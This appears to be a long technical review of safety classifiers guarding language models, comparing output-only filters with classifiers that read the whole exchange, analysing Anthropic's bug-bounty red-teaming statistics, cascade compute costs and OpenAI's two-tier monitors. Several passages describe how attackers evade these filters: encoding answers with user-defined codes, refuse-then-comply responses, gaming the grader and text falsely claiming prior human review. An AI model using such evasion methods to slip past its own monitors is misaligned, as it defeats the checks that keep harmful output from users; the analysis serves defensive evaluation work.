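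The rule missed 32 harmful responses, all to safe prompts. Of these, 29 were low severity and three were medium. All seven high-severity responses followed prompts that already looked harmful, so for a developer worried only about the worst outcomes, the rule's main drawback would be unnecessary reviews. But seven cases are too few to establish that safe prompts never lead to severe responses, and annotators wrote the prompts to cover the severity scale, not to match real traffic.

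Hu and colleagues also found that language models were worse at grading responses than prompts. GPT-5's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.87 for separating harmful prompts from safe ones and 0.31 for responses. Harmful responses are rarer, which lowers the score. Of 329 mistakes on responses, 233 were false alarms, and almost half of the 329 involved educational or explanatory text. A safe answer to a question about self-harm may contain many of the same words as a harmful one. They say their results are a reason to test filters that read responses, but do not show that such filters work.

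### Removing filters from the 2025 system

Sharma and colleagues measured how much each of their system's two filters contributed against real attackers. They took a random 10% of the prompts from their red-teaming programme and counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| Configuration | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
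| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, input classifier and output-only classifier | 0.5% |

Success in the first row is low because the attackers often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the filters, so even a model without safeguards didn't answer the original question. The input classifier removed most of the remaining successes, and the output-only classifier cut what was left by three quarters. That last reduction shows how much an output-only classifier adds to an input classifier, which may differ from how well it would do alone.

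These results are for the prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. An input classifier that strict will stop many attacks because it blocks so much traffic. Sharma and colleagues later reached a lower attack success rate on the same prompts with an improved system that refused about 1.74% of traffic, but nobody had designed those attacks to beat it.

In separate tests, output-only classifiers did better on unfamiliar jailbreaks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a new jailbreak changes the prompt more than the answer, so the text given to an output-only classifier stays much the same. They also noticed that the unfamiliar jailbreaks tended to damage the model's answers, which may have made the answers look more suspicious.

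### The missing comparison

These tests measure the effect of showing a classifier the response as well as the prompt, whereas Anthropic's 2026 change added the prompt to what its response filter sees. To test this change on labelled data, researchers would need to train the same model twice, once on responses alone and once on full exchanges. They would then set both versions to the same refusal rate and test them on disguised answers, including some where the prompt contains the key to decoding them.

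An arXiv search in October 2026 found no study that used disguised answers to compare classifiers shown only the response with classifiers also shown the prompt. Mishra and colleagues did not test any classifier on responses alone. Such a test might have revealed little about obfuscation anyway, because their prompts were direct harmful requests, prompt injections and ordinary chats. A plain list of steps for breaking into a network looks harmful whatever the question was, so seeing the prompt may add little. The theory predicts a large benefit only when the response is disguised and the prompt explains its meaning.

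### When the question makes a harmless answer look bad

Giving a classifier the prompt can also make it worse at judging responses. If harmful answers usually follow harmful questions in the training data, the classifier can learn to judge the question and give too little weight to the answer. It may then block a refusal or safety advice given in response to a harmful question.

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing only the prompt affects how classifiers judge a response. They paired each of 250 safe responses first with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, asked each classifier to judge the response, and measured how much more often it labelled the responses unsafe when the prompt was unsafe.

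| Classifier | Increase in "unsafe" verdicts, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 42.4 |
| WildGuard | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.8 |
| Granite Guardian | 14.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 13.2 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 6.0 |
| NemoGuard | 0.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.0 |

Some of these changes could be correct, since a response's meaning can depend on the prompt, but that is unlikely to explain a 42-point increase on responses chosen for being safe.

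The two classifiers with almost no increase use separate instructions for judging prompts and judging responses, which Lek and colleagues credit for the result. ShieldGemma's zero increase is weaker evidence than NemoGuard's result, because two of ShieldGemma's three sizes rarely flagged anything at the standard threshold and had F1 scores below 0.3 on two of the three response benchmarks. NemoGuard's F1 scores on the same benchmarks ranged from 0.77 to 0.92, so a classifier can detect harmful responses well without judging responses by their prompts.

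Lek and colleagues' own classifier, LLaDA-Guard, takes another approach. In the notation used earlier, with $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the response, Bayes' rule splits the evidence into two parts:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{harm}\mid x,y)}{P(\text{safe}\mid x,y)} = \log\frac{P(\text{harm}\mid x)}{P(\text{safe}\mid x)} + \log\frac{p(y\mid x,\text{harm})}{p(y\mid x,\text{safe})}.$$

The first term on the right measures how suspicious the prompt is before any response. The second measures how much more likely the response is under the label "harmful" than under "safe", given the prompt. LLaDA-Guard uses only the second term. To estimate it, the classifier hides some words of the response and measures how well it can fill them in under each label. The classifier still uses the prompt to interpret the response, but a suspicious prompt does not directly count against the response.

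Dropping the first term hurts detection when the prompt contains most of the evidence, as in the food flavorings example. If the instruction to rename chemicals and the odd sentence in the response are independent evidence, as that example assumed, the second term is the same with or without the instruction. A classifier that used only this term could not tell the coded chat from an innocent one with the same odd sentence. The setting that best prevents false alarms may therefore make a filter worse at catching disguised answers.

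The matched test does not show how much of LLaDA-Guard's advantage comes from its scoring method, because it does not include the same model giving a direct verdict. Lek and colleagues also trained it from a different base model and on different data than most of its competitors.

Suitable training data may also reduce these errors. In Mishra and colleagues' collection, at least 93% of responses to prompts labelled malicious are safe, so a classifier that flagged every response to such a prompt would usually be wrong. Llama Guard's precision rose from 0.174 to 0.749 after fine-tuning on this collection. The fine-tuning also taught it a new definition of harm, so better handling of malicious prompts probably explains only part of the gain.

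Classifiers can also wrongly flag a harmless question because of its subject or wording. On PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito", WildGuard was right 77% of the time and Llama Guard 3 95%. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, which has much harder questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness, which suggests the smaller ones did not understand the chemistry well enough to tell dangerous questions from merely difficult ones.

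### Trusting a refusal too much

Training data can also teach a classifier to be too lenient. According to an audit in *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026), the public dataset WildGuardMix contains no response labelled as both a refusal and harmful. In a second dataset, GR-Train, such responses make up 0.26% of the examples with harmful prompts. A classifier trained on this data can learn that refusal wording means the response is safe, although a model can say "I can't help with that" and then give harmful instructions.

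This complicates the finding that most of the evidence appears early. A classifier that relies on an opening refusal will do well on ordinary responses, but an attacker can easily mislead it by getting the model to refuse first and then comply. An exchange classifier checks the response again as it grows, so it may correct the mistake, but only if its training included responses like these.

### Decoding a request before filtering it

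Developers could also translate disguised text into plain language and run an ordinary filter on the translation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) on requests to vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They disguised 100 harmful requests in eleven ways, including as set theory, computer code and text inside an image. The target model first copied out any text in the image and restated the request in a sentence or two. The filter then checked the restatement, and if it passed, the target model answered the original request.

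An attacker can keep trying until one disguise works, so Zhang and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of the eleven succeeded. With $s_a(b) = 1$ when attack $a$ works on request $b$, the success rate over a set of requests $B$ is

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \max_a s_a(b).$$

| Defence | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 94% |
| Best filter alone | 66% | 82% |
| Best filter with decoding | 68% | 70% |

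Decoding helped on only one of the two targets. A single disguise succeeded far less often on average, 17–20% of the time with the best filter alone, but different disguises worked on different requests.

Decoding can remove the details a filter needs. The filters blocked 97.4% of harmful requests in plain text and 43.4% of the same requests written as code, but only 18–27% of the latter after decoding. Filtering the text both before and after decoding lowered overall attack success to 43–69%, but most of the filters then caused 83–91% of harmless requests to fail. These harmless requests came from a benchmark of questions that look dangerous, and the unguarded models already refused 26% and 60% of them.

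Zhang and colleagues also separated the effect of giving a filter missing text from the effect of decoding it. When the harmful request was inside an image, WildGuard blocked 9% of attacks without the image's text, 69% with a decoded restatement of it and 92% with an exact copy. This gives some indirect support to showing exchange classifiers the original prompt instead of a summary. The exact copy also caused filters to block more harmless requests, but the increase varied widely. WildGuard blocked 69% of harmless requests that it had previously let through, while Llama Guard 3's rate rose by 9 percentage points.

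All of this concerns disguised requests, but a developer could apply the same method to disguised answers. When Sharma and colleagues graded attacks, they first had a language model turn encoded answers, such as those in base64, into plain English. This works for codes the decoder already knows. If the user invented the code in the conversation, the decoder also needs the prompt, which makes the system an exchange classifier with an added decoding step. Using the main model as the decoder, as Zhang and colleagues did, would help with codes that are too hard for a smaller classifier, but a streaming filter would have to run that larger model at every check.

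## Human red-teaming of the two designs

The labelled tests do not isolate the benefit of giving a response filter the prompt, so the closest evidence comes from people Anthropic paid to break the two systems. Cunningham and colleagues ran separate bounty campaigns against the two-filter system and the exchange classifier, with both set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Attackers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per query in the exchange classifier. But they found only 15 across both campaigns, and the systems differed in other ways besides the text their filters received.

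### How the campaigns worked

Anthropic recruits attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for software flaws. For the 2025 prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants, from university professors and experienced contractors to newcomers. They estimate that 183 actively took part. Participants had ten questions and could earn up to $15,000. Cunningham and colleagues largely kept this protocol, but used eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered top bounties of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. Participants looked for one strategy that would get detailed answers to all eight questions, and earned more for each question the model answered.

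A language model grades the answers using a rubric for each question. The rubric lists details, such as a temperature or a type of protocol, that recur in answers from a model without safeguards. An attacker's answer passes if its rubric score is at least half that of the unguarded model. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if its answers pass on at least six of the eight questions.

Because the campaigns differed in size, Cunningham and colleagues compare rates:

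$$\text{discovery rate} = 1000\times\frac{\text{high-risk vulnerabilities}}{\text{red-teaming queries}}.$$

The denominator of the vulnerability rate includes only queries from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, which excludes people who used their access for something other than red-teaming. But a filter that refuses more of the attackers' prompts puts more attackers above 5%, which adds their queries to the denominator and lowers the rate even if they find just as many vulnerabilities.

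Attackers can also exploit the grader. Sharma and colleagues found that attackers did this in most of the most successful reports from the 2025 programme. Some reworded a dangerous question until it sounded like ordinary chemistry, and others got the model to write very long answers that earned points through their length. Neither method needs a code that the prompt explains, so reading the prompt gives a classifier no obvious advantage against them.

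Cunningham and colleagues do not say how many of their vulnerabilities were of this kind and how many used reconstruction or obfuscation, so even a clear drop in the total would not show whether the exchange classifier had stopped the disguised answers it was meant to catch.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

Attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the two-filter system, or one per 53,000 queries, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, or one per 113,000. Four of the 13 vulnerabilities let attackers get answers to all eight questions, and the people who found those four reported an average of 27 hours of work. One of the two vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier also let an attacker get all eight answers, after 100 hours of work.

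The ratio of the two rates is

$$\frac{13/695}{2/226} \approx 2.11.$$

The paper's introduction gives the ratio as 2.2. Rounding in the published query counts cannot explain the difference, because it could raise the ratio calculated from them to 2.12 at most. The difference is small compared with the statistical uncertainty.

Anthropic's web post about the paper claims that the exchange classifier "cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half". This is consistent with the 53% drop in the discovery rate, but that rate counts strategies rather than attempts. Someone could use a working strategy a thousand times and add only one to the count, while a strategy that works on five questions adds nothing. Neither the paper nor the post gives the share of individual attempts that succeeded against each system.

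### A test for chance

Suppose that the two systems were equally easy to break, query for query. Each of the 15 vulnerabilities could then have turned up anywhere in the 921,000 queries, and would have fallen in the exchange campaign with probability $226/921 \approx 0.245$. On average, 3.7 of the 15 would land there. The number $X$ that do so follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of seeing two or fewer is

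$$P(X \le 2) = \sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{15}{k}\,0.245^{k}\,0.755^{15-k} \approx 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 = 0.249.$$

If the designs were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about one time in four. Researchers usually treat a difference as established only if this probability is below 0.05. A two-sided test, which also allows for the exchange classifier being worse, gives about 0.5.

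With 95% confidence, the same method puts the two-filter system's true vulnerability rate at between 0.5 and 19 times the exchange classifier's. The data are consistent with the exchange classifier being much better, no better, or moderately worse.

The exchange campaign was probably too small to establish a difference between the two designs. Since the other design's campaign found 13 vulnerabilities, finding even one in the exchange campaign's 226,000 queries would have given a p-value of 0.11. The difference would have been statistically significant only if the exchange campaign had found none, which would have given a p-value of 0.026.

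Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because the calculation treats vulnerabilities as independent. Someone who breaks a system may submit several variations of the same idea, and their next thousand queries are much more dangerous than a beginner's. If a few people found most of the 13 vulnerabilities, the effective sample is smaller than 13.

### Other differences between the systems

The exchange classifier may have done better because it was a larger model. It was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, while the output-only classifier was a smaller internal model. Sharma and colleagues found that robustness rose consistently with classifier size. An output-only classifier as large as Haiku might have closed part of the gap, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report testing one. The output-only classifier probably also used the added linear layer for streaming, and that layer had performed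 worse than a written verdict in the 2025 comparisons.

Greater strictness toward all users is a less likely explanation, because both systems had the same target on WildChat and the exchange classifier later refused a smaller share of production traffic.

The two filters also protected a different model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier protected the more capable Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues do not believe this substantially affects the comparison, because the 2025 results showed that a system's robustness depends largely on its classifiers. In the filter-removal tests described earlier, safety training alone barely lowered attack success.

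This is good evidence that the main model's own refusals contribute little. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the main model's ability, which the 2025 tests did not vary. Opus 4 can probably follow more complicated codes than Sonnet 3.7 while losing less detail, which would help an attacker. If so, the exchange classifier was tested under harder conditions, and the comparison understates its advantage.

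The attackers may also have differed in experience. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced an invitation-only programme on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its participants moved to a new one for Claude Opus 4 in late May 2025. If Cunningham and colleagues drew their data from these programmes, many of the people who attacked the exchange classifier had already practised on its predecessor. That practice would help them, but Anthropic also had more time to learn from earlier attacks and improve its training data.

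### What the hours measure

The gap between 27 and 100 hours is weaker evidence than the twofold difference in rates, even though it is larger, because it compares the average of four people's estimates with the estimate of one person or team. Sharma and colleagues used self-reports to calibrate their own estimate of the total effort in the 2025 programme, and warned that the reports could make the estimate too high. Their 90% confidence interval ran from 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

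The 100-hour figure also applies to only one of the exchange classifier's two vulnerabilities. The other, which yielded answers to six or seven questions, must have taken less than 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues report that the fastest discovery against their final system took 30 hours, longer than the fastest discovery against any other system they tested.

Such averages leave out everyone who failed. If nine people work for 100 hours each without success and a tenth succeeds after 30 hours, the average discovery time is 30 hours, although the group worked 930 hours in total. A fairer measure would divide total hours by the number of discoveries, but Cunningham and colleagues give total hours only for their final system.

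In an earlier contest, in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a two-filter system with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people passed at least the first question, spending about 3,700 hours in total. Four of them passed all eight, though Anthropic accepted only one of their methods as universal and called another borderline. In its May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic estimated that these four needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. The average discovery time for two-filter systems was therefore about 50 hours in this campaign and 27 in another. Because the two campaigns used different classifiers, questions and attackers, a difference between campaigns may have little to do with the design under test.

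In that contest, attackers could also have the grader check their answers repeatedly. Nobody passed the sixth question with fewer than 40 rounds of feedback, and people who had already passed seven questions still needed at least three more hours for the eighth. Someone trying to build a weapon would have no grader and would have to test the instructions in practice. The bounty hours are therefore more useful for comparing systems than for predicting how long a real attacker would need.

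### Two later systems that read the exchange

Cunningham and colleagues later red-teamed two systems that use less compute. One is a cascade, in which a small exchange classifier passes suspicious conversations to a larger one. The other, intended for production, replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. Both judge responses together with their prompts, so their results add data on the general approach. The last column below uses the test for chance to compare each system's record with the two-filter system's 13 vulnerabilities.

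| System | Guarded model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-filter system | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 0.25 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.11 |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.15 |
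| All three that read the exchange | | 993,000 | 8 | 0.0081 | 0.045 |

None of the three differs reliably from the two-filter system by itself. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and the two-filter system's rate is 2.3 times as high. If all four systems were equally easy to break, each of the 21 vulnerabilities would fall in the pooled group with probability $993/1688 \approx 0.588$, and

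$$P(X \le 8) = \sum_{k=0}^{8}\binom{21}{k}\,0.588^{k}\,0.412^{21-k} \approx 0.045.$$

This p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. One more vulnerability in the pooled group would raise it to 0.07, and a two-sided test would double the original figure to 0.09. Still, the results of all three campaigns are in the same direction, which makes a real improvement more plausible than the first comparison alone does.

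The campaigns differed in more than the system under attack, contrary to what pooling assumes. Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions before testing the cascade. In the 2025 programme, the number of successful reports ranged from four on the hardest question to more than 30 on the easiest. An attack has to succeed on six questions to count, so three very resistant questions would be enough to stop any attack from counting. The new questions could therefore have raised or lowered the rate considerably.

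Cunningham and colleagues also changed the incentives by raising the maximum bounty to $35,000, adding a 5% bonus for each answer with at least three-quarters of the unguarded model's detail, and paying less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. The larger prizes probably led participants to work harder on complete jailbreaks, but the lower rewards for partial ones gave them less reason to report an attack that worked on six questions. Participants also received practice questions with rubrics, which improved their submissions and should have made the later systems easier to break.

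Free access may have had the opposite effect on the rate. Participants in the earlier campaigns had API credits, while those in the later ones used a free version of the model. People who do not have to save credits can send more queries for each good idea, and every wasted query makes the system look safer by this measure. In the last campaign, attackers sent 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about 114 an hour.

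The classifiers had also changed. Both later systems used a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer model than the Haiku 3.5 used for the original exchange classifier, and the production system added evidence from the probe. These improvements may explain some of the later systems' success. The pooled result supports the claim that Anthropic's newer systems are harder to break than its old one, but it is weaker evidence that reading the prompt is the reason.

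### No universal jailbreak in 198,000 queries

Red-teamers took 30 hours to find the single high-risk vulnerability in the production system, and none of them got answers to all eight questions that were even half as detailed as the unguarded model's. Both the paper and the web post call this result crucial. The strength of this evidence depends on how many universal jailbreaks a campaign of this size should be expected to find.

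At the original exchange classifier's rate of one in 226,000 queries, the expected number is 0.88, and the chance of finding none is $e^{-0.88} \approx 0.42$. At the two-filter system's rate of four in 695,000, the expected number is 1.14 and the chance of finding none is 0.32. Attackers could easily have found none even if the production system were no better than the one it replaced.

The hours give a similar upper limit. If discoveries come at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of none in 1,736 hours is $e^{-1736\lambda}$, which falls below 5% once $\lambda$ exceeds about one per 580 hours. So the campaign is good evidence against universal jailbreaks that a group like this would find about every hundred hours, but it cannot rule out one that would take the group a thousand hours to find.

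### Experts outside the bounty programme

No bounty hunter found one attack that got the model guarded by the cascade to answer all the questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. However, Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks of this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The footnote doesn't give the number of jailbreaks or the time it took to find them, and the cascade's count of five covers only the bounty programme.

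Government testers had already broken earlier versions. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The testers had documentation of the safeguards, versions of the model with and without protection, and direct access to the classifiers' scores. They could therefore develop an attack on an unprotected model, then adjust it while watching the suspicion score the classifier gave each attempt.

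The testers found several universal jailbreaks, some of which resembled the reconstruction attacks described earlier. They also built a system that automatically refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Another attack, which encoded the harmful conversation, led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching that one weakness. Anthropic does not name the new design, though the move to exchange classifiers would fit the description.

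They also found that some early classifiers let harmful content through if the text falsely claimed that a human had already reviewed it. Anthropic has fixed this weakness, but it matters for filters that read the prompt because it shows that text written to mislead a classifier can work in practice.

*Claude 4 You*, a commentary on the launch of Claude Opus 4, reports second-hand that the research group FAR AI found a simple universal jailbreak of the model's new safeguards in a six-hour test. If the report is accurate, a skilled team needed far less time than the averages from the bounty campaigns suggest. It is unclear which classifier design was running at the time, so the result is not evidence for or against the exchange classifier.

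Bounty campaigns bring in many people with different ideas and test every system against roughly the same kind of opposition. They are less suited to finding out how much a well-equipped team can do. A criminal group would lack the government testers' access to classifier scores, but it could build automated tools and would have no reason to stop when a campaign closed.

Outsiders have little chance to check these counts. All of the paper's authors work at Anthropic, and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) requires participants to get permission before disclosing the questions, the classifiers' details or even attacks that Anthropic has already fixed. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a working jailbreak for weapons questions would be dangerous, but an outside auditor could review the reports without making them public. The programme still offers up to $35,000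 for a new universal jailbreak, and its questions are now about biological threats.

### Bugs that work like jailbreaks

An attacker does not need to fool the classifier if the software around it fails. During development and red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could create effective jailbreaks, and they conclude that developers must test the whole system as well as the classifier. One example is the 2025 bug that let the system keep sending text after the filter had fired. It is fair to exclude such bugs when comparing classifiers, but the attacker still received the harmful text.

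A filter can also stop running. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic said it would treat any period when its output classifiers were down and the model answered harmful questions as somewhat similar to, but worse than, a period when a universal jailbreak was available. Attackers would need no special technique during such an outage, and the answers would not lose detail from being disguised. Reliability matters even more for an exchange classifier that replaces both older filters, because if it goes down, no separate input classifier remains to block the prompt.

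## What checking the whole exchange costs, and how a cascade reduces it

An exchange classifier needs computing power beyond what the main model uses to write its answer. Cunningham and colleagues report that their first exchange classifier used 1.5 times as much as the two-filter system. They then reduced this to 0.28 times, mostly through newer models and better engineering, and partly through the two-stage cascade.

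The two-filter system that Sharma and colleagues tested in 2025 added 23.7% to the compute used by the model it guarded. Cunningham and colleagues say that this overhead and the system's refusal rate limited its use in products. If the two filters still added that much, the exchange classifier would add about 36% and the cascade just under 7%. The real percentages depend on the guarded model, because the same filter adds a smaller percentage to a model that uses more compute.

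### Reading the prompt only once

Suppose a user sends a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the model writes an answer of 500 tokens, and the classifier checks the exchange after every 50 tokens of the answer. If it started from the beginning each time, the first check would read 2,050 tokens, the second 2,100 and the tenth 2,500. Together the ten checks would read

$$\sum_{k=1}^{10}(2000+50k) = 20{,}000+2{,}750 = 22{,}750 \text{ tokens}.$$

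Checking the prompt before the answer begins would add another 2,000. Checking at every token of the answer would raise the total above 1.1 million.

Prompt caching avoids nearly all of this repetition. In the language models behind most chatbots, the internal state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Adding text at the end leaves the earlier states unchanged, so the classifier can store them and process only the 50 new tokens. Over the whole exchange, including the check of the prompt, it processes each token once, for a total of 2,500 tokens, about a ninth of the work needed without caching.

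The stored states still take up memory, and the model has to consult them when it processes each new token. At each check, the classifier also has to reprocess any text that comes after the response. The 2025 template ended with an unfinished sentence for the classifier to complete. If the exchange classifier uses a similar template with a 30-token ending, ten checks add 300 tokens to the 2,500. Checking at every token would add 15,000, so checking in batches is still useful.

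### Why the cost still rises by half

Cunningham and colleagues attribute the remaining 50% increase to the responses, which the larger of the two models now reads instead of the smaller.

A simple formula shows how the increase could arise. Let $I$ be the number of prompt tokens and $O$ the number of response tokens. Set the larger model's price per token at 1, and let $s$ be the smaller model's price relative to it. The two filters then cost $I + sO$, and with caching the exchange classifier costs $I + O$. The ratio is

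$$\frac{I+O}{I+sO}.$$

If prompts and responses are equally long and the smaller model uses a third as much compute, the ratio is $2/(4/3) = 1.5$. These values are only an illustration, because Anthropic does not publish $s$ and other values also give 1.5. Setting the ratio to 1.5 gives $I/O = 2 - 3s$, so under this formula a 50% increase is possible only if the prompts are less than twice as long as the responses.

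The increase varies a great deal with the kind of traffic. With $s = 1/3$, the formula gives these results:

| Prompt tokens | Response tokens | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 500 | 2% |
| 2,000 | 500 | 15% |
| 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 174% |

An exchange classifier would add almost nothing to the costs of a service that answers short questions about long documents, but a service that writes long reports from short requests could pay nearly three times as much as before.

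A developer could also keep both filters and let the smaller one read the prompt along with the response. This would take $I + s(I+O)$ in compute, which is 25% more than the two-filter system when $I = O$ and $s = 1/3$. Testing this would separate the effect of seeing the prompt from the effect of using a larger model. Cunningham and colleagues do not report trying it.

### A small classifier in front of a large one

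Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, and a small model can recognise many of these with little compute. The cascade's first stage is an exchange classifier that reads all the traffic. It is about a third the size of the second stage and uses about a third as much compute per exchange. Cunningham and colleagues set its threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from their internal red-teaming. At that setting, it passes about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

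If reading an exchange with the second stage costs 1, the cascade costs about 1/3 for the first stage plus 0.1 for the second, or 0.43 per exchange. The first stage's share is

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3+0.1}\approx 0.77,$$

which matches the 77% that Cunningham and colleagues report. The calculation assumes that escalated exchanges are of average length. When the first stage flags a response partway through, the second stage has no stored states for that exchange and has to read it from the beginning, but it needs to do this only once.

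The first stage can raise many false alarms because it cannot block anything. A false alarm only sends the conversation to the second stage for a more careful reading. Customers would not accept a filter that refused 10% of ordinary requests. Cunningham and colleagues set the second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations when it runs alone. The cascade blocks a conversation only if both stages flag it, so it refuses at most 0.1% of WildChat conversations. If the first stage escalates about 10% of WildChat, the second stage lets through at least 99% of the conversations it receives.

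The drawback is that the second stage never reads an attack that the first stage misses. The chance of catching an attack is

$$P(\text{caught}) = P(\text{first flags})\times P(\text{second flags}\mid\text{first flags}) \le P(\text{first flags}).$$

If the first stage flags 95% of attacks and the second catches 98% of those, the cascade catches 93% of all attacks. Improving the second stage can't raise that above 95%.

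An attacker therefore needs to fool only the smaller model, which is more likely to be confused by a code that the main model can follow. The low threshold partly makes up for this, because a coded exchange escapes only if it looks ordinary at every check. But Cunningham and colleagues chose the threshold using attacks they already had, so it may not work against new kinds. The cascade did about as well as the single exchange classifier in the bounty campaigns, which is mildly reassuring, although its newer second-stage model may have hidden a loss caused by the first stage.

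Escalating more traffic would reduce this risk fairly cheaply. Doubling the escalation rate to 20% would raise the cascade's total cost by only 23%, because most of the cost comes from the first stage. The largest remaining saving would therefore come from a cheaper first stage, and Anthropic's later production system uses a linear probe for that purpose.

### How much the cascade itself saves

| System | Cost relative to the two-filter system |
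|---|---|
| Two-filter system | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 |
| Updated second-stage classifier, reading all traffic | about 50 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 |

The cascade uses 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier, but only part of that reduction comes from having two stages. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the underlying models and made the software that runs them more efficient. They report that the updated second-stage classifier alone gives a threefold reduction, which is the basis for the third row of the table. Having two stages gives a further 1.8-fold reduction, from 50 to 27.8.

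These figures do not quite agree with the description of the cascade. At a cost of 0.43 per exchange, the second step should save a factor of 2.3, for a total of about 7 ($3 \times 2.3$), but the reported total is 5.4. Cunningham and colleagues do not explain the difference, which may come from rounding. If the first stage cost 43% as much as the second and the escalated traffic came to 13%, the cascade would save a factor of 1.8 and the first stage would still account for 77% of the cost. Unusually long escalated exchanges alone could not explain the gap, because they would reduce the first stage's share to about 60%.

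The comparison with the two-filter system also needs care, because that system's cost of 100 is for older models and software. If the same updates cut its cost to a third, it would cost 33, compared with 50 for a single exchange classifier and 27.8 for the cascade. On this assumption, the cascade saves slightly more than is added by reading the whole exchange with a large model, so it would be slightly cheaper than separate filters rather than almost four times cheaper, as the table suggests.

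### Filtering by topic first

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also describes a two-tier monitor, but its first tier is a fast classifier that checks only whether the content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model determines which category in a list of biological threats the response falls under, if any, and whether the user may see it. The monitor scans users' messages, calls to external tools and the model's final output. OpenAI does not specify whether the monitor judges each response together with its prompt, so it may not be an exchange classifier.

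In OpenAI's tests, the two tiers had the following results:

| Tier | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | separate biology from other conversations | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | separate dangerous biology from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The topic classifier works well as a first stage because it misses few biology conversations. Roughly one in four of its flags are wrong, but these lead only to a further check. Mistakes by the reasoning monitor are more serious because it controls what the user can see. OpenAI accepts that the monitor will sometimes block safe uses in order to catch more dangerous content. The monitor would also perform better on normal traffic than on the test, which consists of borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed.

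Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts, whereas a topic classifier only has to recognise the subject, which is easier. An innocent excuse doesn't help the attacker, because a question about growing a virus is about biology whatever reason the user gives. But a topic classifier also escalates questions from biology students and doctors, so it saves less compute on a service with many scientific users. The second tier probably uses a lot of compute too, since a reasoning model writes out its thinking before reaching a verdict.

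The two designs may also fail against different attacks. Replacing the names of reagents with food flavorings, or putting the answer in a riddle, hides the subject, which a topic classifier relies on. A classifier trained on jailbreaks can flag the disguised wording as suspicious without identifying what it hides. Neither company has tested the two kinds of first stage against the same attacks. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute found one jailbreak that got past every layer of protection around GPT-5, but it doesn't explain how the jailbreak got past the first tier.

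According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the first tier now covers cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry, and combines an updated topic classifier with others that read the main model's internal activations. A flag from any of these classifiers sends the content to the second tier, so an attacker has to get past all of them at once, but each one's false alarms add to the second tier's work.

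For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs activation classifiers that detect signs that the model is about to produce harmful content. When one fires, the system stops showing new text to the user until a separate check is complete, then either blocks the response or continues. This is closer to Anthropic's approach, because the first check detects signs of harm and not only a subject. The pause also prevents the user from reading further while the second stage checks the exchange, which could otherwise happen in any streaming cascade. A false alarm makes the user wait briefly. OpenAI's descriptions don't say how much compute these monitors use or what share of traffic they escalate, so we cannot compare their savings with Anthropic's.

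### Could a much smaller model do the first check?

Since the first stage uses most of the cascade's compute, a developer might try a far smaller model there. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters that can judge a prompt, a response or the two together. The paper compares its F1 scores with those of six guard models of 7 to 27 billion parameters.

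| Model | Parameters | Average F1, prompts | Average F1, responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 87.7 | 82.7 |
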